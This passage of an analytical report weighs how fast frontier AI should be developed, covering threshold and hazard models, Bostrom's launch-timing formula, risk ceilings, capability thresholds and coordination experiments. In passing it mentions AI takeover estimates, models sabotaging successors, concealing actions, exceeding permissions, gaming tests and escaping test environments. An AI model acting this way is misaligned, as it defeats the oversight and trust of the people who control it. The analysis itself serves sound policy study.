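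Their theorems don't directly cover a threshold, because they assume that each further step with a bad technology does more harm, whereas a technology with a threshold looks good until the developer crosses it. Part of the reasoning still applies. If a crossing is immediately visible, staying at a tested level is safe. So if a developer that knows more than society and is more willing to gamble still declines the next step, society should prefer that it stop there. If a crossing can go unnoticed, staying put is also a gamble, so this argument fails. The case for banning developers from exceeding the limit, rather than fining them, doesn't depend on early signs.

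Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight. They argue that more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and that developers have learned a great deal by continuing. This record is good evidence against the letter if AI harm gives early signs. If the harm has a threshold and gives no warning, the record shows at most that AI hadn't crossed that threshold by June 2026, when they published this judgment.

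## Whether slowing down lowers the total risk

Deploying AI more slowly gives people more time to learn, but it also means spending longer at each level of deployment. If the AI systems already in use could cause a catastrophe, that extra time adds risk. Slowing down can therefore either raise or lower the total risk incurred in reaching a given level.

### Two parts of the hazard

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) credits the distinction between state risk and step risk to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For AI, state risk comes from models in use, which may act against their developers' intentions at any time, and step risk comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows.

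Let s(x) be the state hazard per year at level x, and k(x) the step hazard per unit of progress. In a short time dt at pace v, a developer advances by dx = v·dt and adds s(x)dt + k(x)dx to its cumulative hazard. Since dt = dx/v, the total on the way from 0 to X is

H = ∫ [s(x)/v + k(x)] dx, from x = 0 to x = X

Halving the pace doubles the accumulated state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. With a state hazard of 1% a year and a step hazard of 4% for the whole climb, the total hazard H is 0.05 if the climb takes one year and 0.14 if it takes ten. During a pause, the state hazard keeps accumulating but the step hazard does not.

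In the classical model, the threshold is unknown and everyone notices at once when it is crossed, so the risk is pure step risk. That makes s zero and k(x) the hazard rate from the stopping rule, F′(x)/[1 − F(x)]. Integrating this rate up to X gives −ln[1 − F(X)], so the probability of catastrophe is F(X) regardless of the pace.

Comparing risks at a fixed date can make slowing down look safer than it is. If there is only step risk, and it is the same at every level, a developer that goes half as fast has incurred half the hazard by 2030. But it has also got only half as far, and it will face the other half of the hazard if it goes the rest of the way.

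### Faster growth as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. In their simplest model, all the risk is state risk. The hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, and the cumulative hazard over all future time is

∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

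where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Faster progress means less time at each level, which makes the total smaller. If the total is infinite because the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain anyway, and a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely.

Standing still forever is the worst policy in this model, because any constant hazard above zero eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through nuclear standoffs and the arrival of new biotechnology again.

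This argument gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. In a fuller model, the reason is wealth. People choose what share z of the consumption that technology allows they will take. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α·z^β, where A is the level of technology, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if z stays the same. People can lower z by, for example, banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society consumes everything it can, so the hazard rises as technology improves. As the society gets richer, it becomes willing to give up more consumption for survival, as in Jones's models, and the hazard eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

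In their numerical example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises to just under 0.2% over about another 25 years, and then declines. In the long run, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but so much goes to safety that consumption grows by only 0.8%, while the hazard falls by 0.4% a year. The chance that no catastrophe ever happens is 65%. If the world could jump ten years ahead, the hazard would immediately rise to 0.12%, but the chance of lasting survival would increase by 0.7 percentage points because the world would skip a dangerous decade.

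The example uses a utility curvature of 1.5. With log utility or anything less curved, people never become willing to spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run at any rate of growth. The model also assumes that a single planner sets safety policy for the whole world and does it well.

The philosopher Thorstad had a different objection to an earlier version of the model. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he complained that it attributed the risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. In the 2024 model, technology itself raises the hazard, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this model robust to his criticism.

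For AI, I think the bigger problem is that their simplest result requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together, as they acknowledge. In their counterexample, safety measures improve over time however fast A grows, so the hazard rate after t years is A/(1 + t)². If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite. Stagnation, with A staying at 1, is safest and gives a 37% chance of survival. Speeding up AI alone could resemble this case, because legislatures and safety researchers wouldn't automatically speed up with it.

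### A finite safest speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model the danger of introducing new technologies. They make this hazard rate proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the rate of progress, so the hazard per unit of progress is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, running two experiments at once is as dangerous as running them one after the other, which makes this ordinary step risk. If ζ is greater than 1, the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation, so running both at once is more dangerous.

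Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude, in the abstract of a December 2025 version, that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes a passage explaining that convexity can make this rate finite. The rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

A made-up example with ζ = 2 shows why. For a climb from 0 to 1 at a steady pace v, the cumulative hazard is

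H(v) = s/v + k·v

As the speed v increases, s/v falls and kv rises. Setting the derivative of their sum, −s/v² + k, to zero gives a safest speed of √(s/k). With s = 0.01 and k = 0.04, the safest speed is 0.5.

| Pace | Years from 0 to 1 | State hazard | Step hazard | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.104 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
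| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

If the step hazard were 0.04 at every pace, a faster climb would always be safer, and the total risk would approach 0.04 as the climb became instantaneous. The case for a speed limit in this example therefore depends entirely on the convexity. Some convexity is plausible in AI because, if the number of people able to check new models is fixed, releasing twice as many models a year leaves half as much attention for each.

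2PM draws a much stronger conclusion from the paper: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But the safest speed can be above zero and still be slower than the present speed. A developer moving at a pace of 2 in the example could more than halve its total hazard by slowing to 0.5. To know whether AI is moving faster or slower than the safest speed, someone would have to estimate how dangerous existing systems are per year and how much haste adds to the danger of new ones.

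### Counting the people who die while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts ordinary deaths among the harms of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares launching it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

The paper uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the basic model, those interests are their expected years of life. On this view, extinction is very bad because it kills everyone alive, but the loss of later generations doesn't add to the harm.

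Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch of superintelligence everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a risk p of immediate extinction is acceptable as long as (1 − p)·1,400 is more than 40, which means p must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

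Most of the paper is about a less extreme choice, in which waiting makes the launch safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which safety work lowers the launch risk. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If it is already lower, people should launch at once. The table applies his formula to several rates of progress.

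| Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety work is very productive, because the work soon removes most of the risk. It is also short when safety work is unproductive, unless the starting risk is very high, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell. The best wait is longest when safety work is moderately productive.

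Discounting at 3% a year lengthens the nine-year wait in the 5% row to 15 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can instead favor an earlier launch. People who value each additional year less as their lives get longer should wait somewhat longer. Bostrom also argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

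### Objections to the premise

Critics have mostly attacked the person-affecting premise and the narrow measure of welfare that goes with it. Besides more years of life for themselves, many people alive today want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to continue after they are gone. These critics argue that a calculation that leaves out such wishes doesn't describe even the interests of existing people.

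Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive without superintelligence. The highest risk they would accept to have superintelligence now rather than never falls from 97% to 49%. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much, it falls to 9%.

The premise also affects how long to wait. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, the relevant yearly risk of waiting is the chance of extinction from other causes, not the death rate. This example uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.1% a year and assumes that a successful launch would end that danger. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, this person should wait 17 years, until it is about 0.4%. Bostrom's formula gives a wait of three years, with a launch risk of 10%.

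Other critics point out that a surgeon operates only on a patient who consents, whereas a launch would also affect people who don't want radically longer lives. Some fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Valuing a failed launch at minus 1,400 years of good life also lowers the first limit to 49%. Others object that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom considers this and agrees that effective anti-aging therapies could justify waiting for decades.

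In reply to the main objection, Bostrom has said that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible view. He also argues that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live in the distant future. That is a fair reason to study the premise, but anyone who gives substantial weight to later generations should not use the 97% figure.

### Why a late pause can be worth more

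Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it. Until the system is built, researchers can only work on weaker ones and guess which results will carry over. Once it is built, they can test it directly and use its abilities to help with the research. He assumes progress will be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, roughly at its earlier rate for several years, and very slow after that.

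Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year before the system exists would lower the launch risk from 20% to 19%, while an extra year afterward would lower it from 20% to 10%. About 2.5% of people would die during either year. By Bostrom's measure, only the later delay is worthwhile. He summarizes his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, and sometimes also to build it faster so that researchers reach that more productive period sooner.

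A late pause also allows people to decide with better evidence. Bostrom models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. At the start, that risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. If the system doesn't improve between tests, one pass lowers the average to 20%, and a second pass lowers it to 12%. A failure at the first test raises it to 80%. So it makes more sense to plan how to respond to test results than to fix a launch date in advance. The calculation assumes that the system can't recognize a test and behave well only during it.

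*Bootstrapping to viatopia* makes a related argument for starting with a pause of just one month. The leading country could plausibly do this alone without losing its lead, and could extend the pause if it became clear during the month that more time would help. People would then choose the total length with advice from better AI and much more information than they would have if they committed to a long pause today.

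A late pause is risky because it comes when AI capability is at its most dangerous level. Bostrom himself thinks that systems close to superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons, and that this favors a shorter pause. His models also assume that all the extinction risk from AI comes at launch. If developers could lose control of a system while training or testing it, the swift approach would carry step risk too. Developers who don't know where the threshold is might cross it before the planned pause begins.

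A pause can also raise the total risk if progress is faster afterward. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a halt on AI development, leading to a sudden leap when it ends. In the safest-speed example, a developer that pauses for a year and then makes the whole climb in one year at a pace of 1 faces a total hazard of 0.06. Moving steadily at 0.5 would also take two years, but the total hazard would be 0.04.

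### When delay does lower the risk

The case for delay is strongest when people use the time to build safety knowledge that makes later steps less dangerous. Suppose the remaining climb has a step hazard of K, the current level has a state hazard of s a year, and safety research lowers K at a rate of a per year. After waiting T years and then making the climb quickly, the total is

H(T) = s·T + K·e^(−aT)

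Waiting lowers the total risk at first only if a·K is larger than s. With K = 0.2 and s = 0.01, research has to lower the remaining hazard by more than 5% a year. If research lowers it by 20% a year, the best wait is about seven years, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 11%. At 4% a year, any wait raises the total risk. This simple formula assumes that research doesn't also make the current level safer. If it did, waiting would look better.

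The value of a pause also depends on where the knowledge comes from. If researchers can learn what they need from existing models, extra months are useful. If they need stronger models, *a* is close to zero until someone builds them, and an early pause mostly adds state risk. Amodei's case for slowing down relies on existing models being good enough to learn from.

Nobody can yet check directly whether slowing down lowers the total risk. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. In the example, a six-week delay would break even if it lowered the remaining hazard by about 0.6%, a change too small to detect in the probability of something that has never happened.

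Developers could measure failures in tests instead. Before a pause, they could choose a set of tasks and count how often their models exceed their permissions or conceal what they are doing. After the pause, they could repeat the same tests on models of the same ability, with outsiders adding tasks that the developers haven't seen. They would need roughly 12,000 runs of each model to reliably tell a failure rate of 4 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000.

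A lower failure rate after a pause would not prove that the pause helped, since researchers might have made the same progress without it. Developers would have to show that the pause moved staff or computing power into safety research, and that failures then fell faster than before. The improvement would also have to carry over to the next, stronger model. Otherwise the pause would have made the current model safer but done little to reduce the risk from the next one.

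## Fixed limits: capability thresholds, risk ceilings and deadlines

Finding the best pace requires an estimate of the damage function, and nobody has a reliable one for AI. A regulator can instead set a limit, such as a capability that triggers stricter safeguards, a maximum risk per month or a maximum delay. Inspectors then only have to check whether developers comply. Choosing the limit still requires a judgment about harm, but a rough one is sometimes enough.

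### Safe minimum standards

Conservation economists call such a limit a safe minimum standard. *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* traces the idea to a 1952 book by Ciriacy-Wantrup, who wanted policy to maintain a base level of conservation, usually a physical quantity, "under all conditions". Later writers have disagreed about what the standard is and how to determine it. Nævdal (2013), in *Safe Minimum Standard (SMS)*, gives a simple version in which decision-makers sort possible actions into risky and non-risky, and choose only from the non-risky ones.

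That rule doesn't account for the cost of the safe actions. In *Optimal exploitation of renewable resources under uncertainty and the extinction of species*, Mitra and Roy (2006) study when a manager who weighs costs and benefits would end up with a safe standard anyway. The manager harvests a resource, such as a fish stock, that grows at a partly random rate. Whatever the stock's starting size, the best policy may be to preserve it or to let it die out. The best policy may also preserve the stock only if it starts above a certain size, which is then the safe standard. Which of these is best depends on how the stock grows, how large the shocks are, how people value the harvest and how much they discount the future. A regulator who knew all that could probably estimate a damage function too.

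*Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* (Margolis and Nævdal, 2004) derives conditions under which a regulator can dismiss a safe minimum standard, and others under which the standard is the best policy by ordinary economic criteria. It finds that a regulator needs only limited information about damages and risks to check these conditions.

The earlier stopping rule shows how that is possible, although it isn't their model. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, any crossing would be noticed immediately, and every level up to 0.3 has proved safe. Let d be the yearly equivalent of the damage, as a multiple of the full benefit of AI. Going further is a mistake if d is at least 0.4, so a regulator who is sure that it is can defend a limit at 0.3 without knowing whether d is 0.5 or 500. If there is only a 10% chance that a threshold exists, the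 regulator has to be sure that d is at least 9.4, which is a much stronger claim but still doesn't require an estimate of d.

For AI, it is hard to find actions that carry no risk of catastrophe. If crossing the threshold can go unnoticed, the levels already reached may not be safe, and if models already in use could cause a catastrophe, staying at the current level isn't safe either. A limit can then only reduce the risk, and someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

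### Capability thresholds

Developers' own limits mostly avoid that decision. A capability threshold names an ability and requires stricter safeguards for models that have it, without giving a probability of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds called High and Critical. According to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

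OpenAI acted on suspicion in both cases, which makes sense because it is much easier to show by testing that a model can do something than that it can't. But nothing guarantees that a named threshold matches the level at which harm begins. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face seven weeks before the company declared any model Critical.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also relies on judgment. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, the company said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Version 3 of the policy, in force since 24 February, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no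 longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So the policy would no longer commit Anthropic to stop if a delay needed for safety would let a competitor catch up.

Regulators could also limit the computing power used in training. An *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as straightforward to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk, because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. The think tank IFP would set thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research and give developers that exceed one incentives to move resources elsewhere. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the limit for a pause should depend on how long a skilled team would need to break out of it, rather than sit at the dangerous capability itself, so that there is time to respond.

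### One percent a month

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed limiting the risk directly. The project, a group that forecasts AI progress, lists four options for the US government and suggests starting with the simplest:

- Developers temporarily stop improving their most capable models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- They use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research.
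- They do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Each company keeps its existential risk below a maximum, such as 1% per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

The project would combine only some of these, using either the second or the third. It considers the last the best regime if governments can carry it out well, because a company could comply by making its models safer as well as by slowing down. For instance, the company might use a more expensive but safer training method, or withdraw a model that has tried to sabotage its successor. A rule about computing power slows safe and dangerous projects alike. In November the group published a more concrete proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

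The 1% is a worked example. It assumes 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The project thinks good regulation could lower this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China, and it spreads the 40% over three companies. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times as much per hour.

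A monthly cap on risk doesn't limit the total risk unless something also limits the number of months. Three companies at 1% each create a combined hazard of 3% a month, which gives a 42% chance of catastrophe over 18 months. If the cap stretches that period to 30 months and the companies stay at it throughout, the chance rises to 59%.

If the threshold is fixed and people learn nothing about it except that they have survived so far, the pace of deployment doesn't change the total risk of reaching a given level, so a cap on monthly risk wouldn't lower it. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, reaching level 0.5 means a cumulative hazard of 0.69, or a 50% chance of catastrophe. A cap of 3% a month spreads this risk over at least 23 months, and a cap of 1% spreads it over at least 69. The cap helps only if people use the extra months to make the later steps safer.

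### How much safety knowledge a ceiling requires

Gan builds a model around this condition. A developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, over the same period as in the AI Futures Project's example. In the notation of the previous section, the hazard rate per month is

λ = [s(x) + k(x)·v]·e^(−q)

The bracket contains the state and step hazards before any protection, and q is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to q halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

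The regulator promises to keep λ within a risk ceiling and to meet a deadline, under which no capability level may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline represents a rival that could overtake a slower developer. Gan asks whether the regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

His ceiling is 4.92% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard rate can exceed 1. At this rate, the catastrophe would arrive after about 11 days on average.) Safety knowledge has to cut the hazard by that factor, so q must be at least 4.05, the natural log of the ratio.

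The developer in Gan's model normally uses 5% of its computing power for safety, which adds 0.086 to q each month at the productivity Gan fits. Using all of it would multiply the computing power for safety by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.74, because returns diminish and some learning requires no dedicated computing power. q can therefore rise by at most 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.

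The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay, so the risk ceiling appears feasible if safety research is as productive as the fitted value. The minimum time needed to meet the ceiling is inversely proportional to that productivity. If productivity is less than 0.57 times the fitted value, even 30 months spent only on safety research would be too short, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline, however it orders the work or times its pauses.

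### Learning first, then catching up

The 0.57 is a minimum that leaves out the need to develop anything. To find a policy that works, Gan has the developer spend the first 12 months on safety research alone and then follow the full-speed development path one year late. He calls this learn-then-replay.

The replay takes only a small share of the developer's computing power because that power doubles every six months. Capability research takes half of it at full speed, but a year later the same amount of research takes only an eighth. The other seven eighths can go to safety, so knowledge keeps growing almost as fast as during the first year.

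This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 to q and the replay adds 2.78. The total, 4.74, is one halving more than the earlier 4.05 because the hazard is twice as high during the last step of development. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan's results don't show whether any policy could keep both promises.

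If research productivity is 0.69, below the fitted value, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, while Gan's equations give about 88% at full speed. At the fitted productivity, the chances are 2% with learn-then-replay and 75% at full speed. Gan compares the 8% with the 75%, although the two figures assume different productivities.

Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two, because they get nothing until month 30. The five-year loss is small only because services become so much more valuable later. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the version of the policy that loses the least value would require 7.5 months of learning and give up 4.1% of five-year value.

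Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate under every rule. I find this hard to believe for a company that has no customers for 30 months, because it would need loans or government money to build new data centers. Without that growth, the replay again needs its full half of the computing power, leaving less for safety.

The policy also requires that lessons from early models apply to later ones. If half of the knowledge loses its value by the end of the period, learn-then-replay needs slightly more than the fitted productivity. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, a 12-month pause lowers total risk the most when it starts after about nine months. This agrees with Bostrom's argument for a late pause, but the gain over starting immediately is only 3 percentage points, and a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

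### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75%, the 40% and the year of delay all come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan fits the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which is his own reading of the project's example. The results therefore show what those judgments imply, but they are not independent evidence that safety research is this productive.

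Many people consider 75% far too high. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, and reruns the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The bounds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 each time, but he lowers the ceiling in proportion, to 0.18% a month in the 5% case, so the hazard still has to fall by a factor of 57. He also assumes a pause cuts the hazard by the same proportion as before.

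The reruns therefore show that the bounds depend on how far the hazard has to fall, whatever its starting point. Someone who expects a 5% risk may still need a different policy. If the ceiling stayed at 4.92% a month, full speed would satisfy it in the 5% case, because the hazard would peak at about 4.4%. People who disagree about the danger of AI could then agree on the ceiling but disagree about whether it requires slowing down.

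If the transition is slower, taking 36 months at full speed, the bounds fall to 0.50 and 0.59. The five-year loss under learn-then-replay also rises from 13% to 43%, because customers wait 48 months.

### The same ceiling can leave very different risks

Together, Gan's ceiling and deadline guarantee only that the chance of catastrophe is at most 77%, which is higher than the 75% chance at full speed. The actual risk depends on what developers do within the limits. The table compares policies at the fitted productivity.

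| Policy | Longest delay | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | none | 75% |
| Slow down only when the hazard reaches the ceiling | 12 months | 64.5% |
| Fixed shares: 8% for capability research, 25% for safety | 12 months | 16% |
| Cheapest learn-then-replay | 7.5 months | 8% |
| Learn-then-replay with all spare computing power for safety | 12 months | 2% |

The developer in the second row moves extra computing power into safety research only when its hazard reaches the ceiling, after about 13 months. Its hazard then stays at the ceiling for the remaining 17 months, which account for most of its risk. A cap on total risk over the whole period would at least rule this out.

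The third row is close to the option that the AI Futures Project considers inferior to a risk ceiling. The project argues that fixed shares slow development mostly at low capability levels, whereas time is most valuable later, when AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, fixed shares do much better than the ceiling because slowing down early builds knowledge sooner. When he makes safety research scale with computing power, the ceiling does slightly better. The disagreement is largely about whether safety research becomes more productive over time, which researchers could study.

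If safety research is weak, slowing down to stay under a ceiling can raise the risk. Suppose safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, but full speed still carries a 75% risk. Slowing down enough to meet the ceiling then takes 25 months of delay and raises the risk to 82%, because the hazard is lower but lasts much longer. If weaker research also raises the risk at full speed to 94%, meeting the ceiling lowers it to 88% but takes 33 months. Neither case meets the deadline.

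Fixed shares have the opposite weakness. They keep development on schedule however productive safety research is, so if the research is less productive than expected, risk increases instead of development slowing. If the research achieved nothing, fixed shares would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points.

### Who could measure a monthly hazard

A risk ceiling requires someone to estimate the hazard. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside assessors the same access as a company's employees and taking a weighted average of their estimates. It acknowledges that companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and that a government could use the estimates to punish a company it dislikes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, already publishes reports on developers' risks, but the one the project discusses contains no numerical risk estimates.

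*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI systems do the forecasting. An outside body would build several systems on frontier models and let them read every developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific events, such as a biological disaster, within one, three, six and twelve months. This could be faster and more consistent than a human panel. But systems built on similar models may overlook the same risks, and a model with hidden faults might assess its successor poorly.

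Nobody could check either kind of estimate against catastrophes. If the hazard were 1% a month for each company, 300 company-months would still have a 5% chance of passing without a catastrophe. Three companies would need more than eight years to collect that much evidence, and their models would have changed completely by then. Assessors could build a track record on smaller events, such as models breaking out of their test environments. That would reveal careless forecasters, but skill at predicting small accidents may not carry over to a catastrophe with a different cause.

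Whether a company exceeds a risk limit can also depend on how assessors' estimates are combined. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 1% and the mean is 3.7%. Under a 1% limit, the company could have to stop if the mean is used instead of the median.

### When the limit is above the threshold

If a capability limit is set above the true threshold, developers can cross the threshold while following the rules. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 has an even chance of being too high. A limit that is too high may still do some good if going further past the threshold makes the damage worse, or if there is a second threshold above the limit. Otherwise it only reduces the benefits of AI, and it may do harm if developers take permission to reach 0.5 as evidence that 0.5 is safe.

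Even a regulator who knew the threshold would need to set the limit below it if nobody could measure capability exactly. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, crossing it does harm equal to twice the full benefit of AI, and a developer's true capability differs from its measured capability by a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best limit on measured capability is then 0.38, which leaves a 0.9% chance of crossing the threshold. With perfect measurement, the best limit would be 0.5.

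Errors in estimating a hazard could be much larger. If assessors underestimate it tenfold, three companies that each appear to be at the 1% limit have a combined hazard of 30% a month, and the chance of catastrophe within a year is 97% instead of 30%. A regulator could guard against this by making the ceiling ten times stricter. In Gan's scenario, this raises the minimum productivity at which any policy works from 0.57 to 0.90, and the minimum for learn-then-replay from 0.69 to 1.03. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay could meet the stricter ceiling with just under one more month of delay. At a productivity of 0.69, the delay would have to rise from 12 months to about 25.

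## Several developers facing one threshold

So far, this report has assumed that one decision-maker chooses the pace, and has represented a rival, if at all, only as a deadline. But several companies in at least two countries are building frontier AI, and a catastrophe caused by one of them could ruin them all. Whether they can hold back together depends partly on how well they know where the threshold is.

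### A threshold everyone can see

Suppose three developers know that disaster follows if their combined level of deployment passes 0.5, and each is deploying at a third of that level. A developer that deploys more would destroy its own business along with the others', so it doesn't, even without a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett, who studied climate treaties with this structure, wrote that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Staying at the threshold is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no developer gains by changing only its own choice.

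Crossing the threshold can also be an equilibrium. If two of the developers are going to cross it anyway, the third prevents nothing by holding back and gives up benefits in the meantime. So the developers need to trust each other to hold back, but they don't need anyone to punish cheating.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in laboratory experiments. Groups cooperated to avoid a known threshold even when they didn't know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty about the threshold at which cooperation collapses.

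Five hundred students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that they couldn't spend. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The students announced non-binding pledges and then bought their chips. When the threshold was uncertain, a computerized spinning wheel picked it afterwards from a range that everyone knew.

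| Threshold, in chips | Expected loss to a player if the group is one chip short of the safe total | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. In the last three rows, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7%.

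The expected losses explain the collapse. Withholding a €1 chip saves a player €0.95, because they also give up €0.05 of their own payoff. That is worthwhile if it adds €0.75 to their expected loss, but not if it adds €1.50. Withholding pays once the range exceeds 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The group should still reach the safe total even in the widest range, because each player would then end up with €30, against €20 if everyone bought only the cheap chips. But the player who withholds a chip bears only a tenth of the group's expected loss.

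For AI, taking one more step corresponds to withholding a chip in the experiments. Narrowing the threshold's range from 100 chips to 20 changed the outcome very little, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 changed it completely. If these results carry over to AI, better research on the threshold helps only once it narrows the range enough, and nobody can locate an AI threshold nearly that precisely.

However, the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, if each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would be at 158 chips and even the widest range would be on the safe side. A developer that takes its own extinction seriously has far more at stake than a student with €15, though one that counts only the value of the company may not.

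The players' task was also easier than the real problem because they knew the probabilities, a limit that *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when damage is only gradual.

### Rivals who learn from surviving

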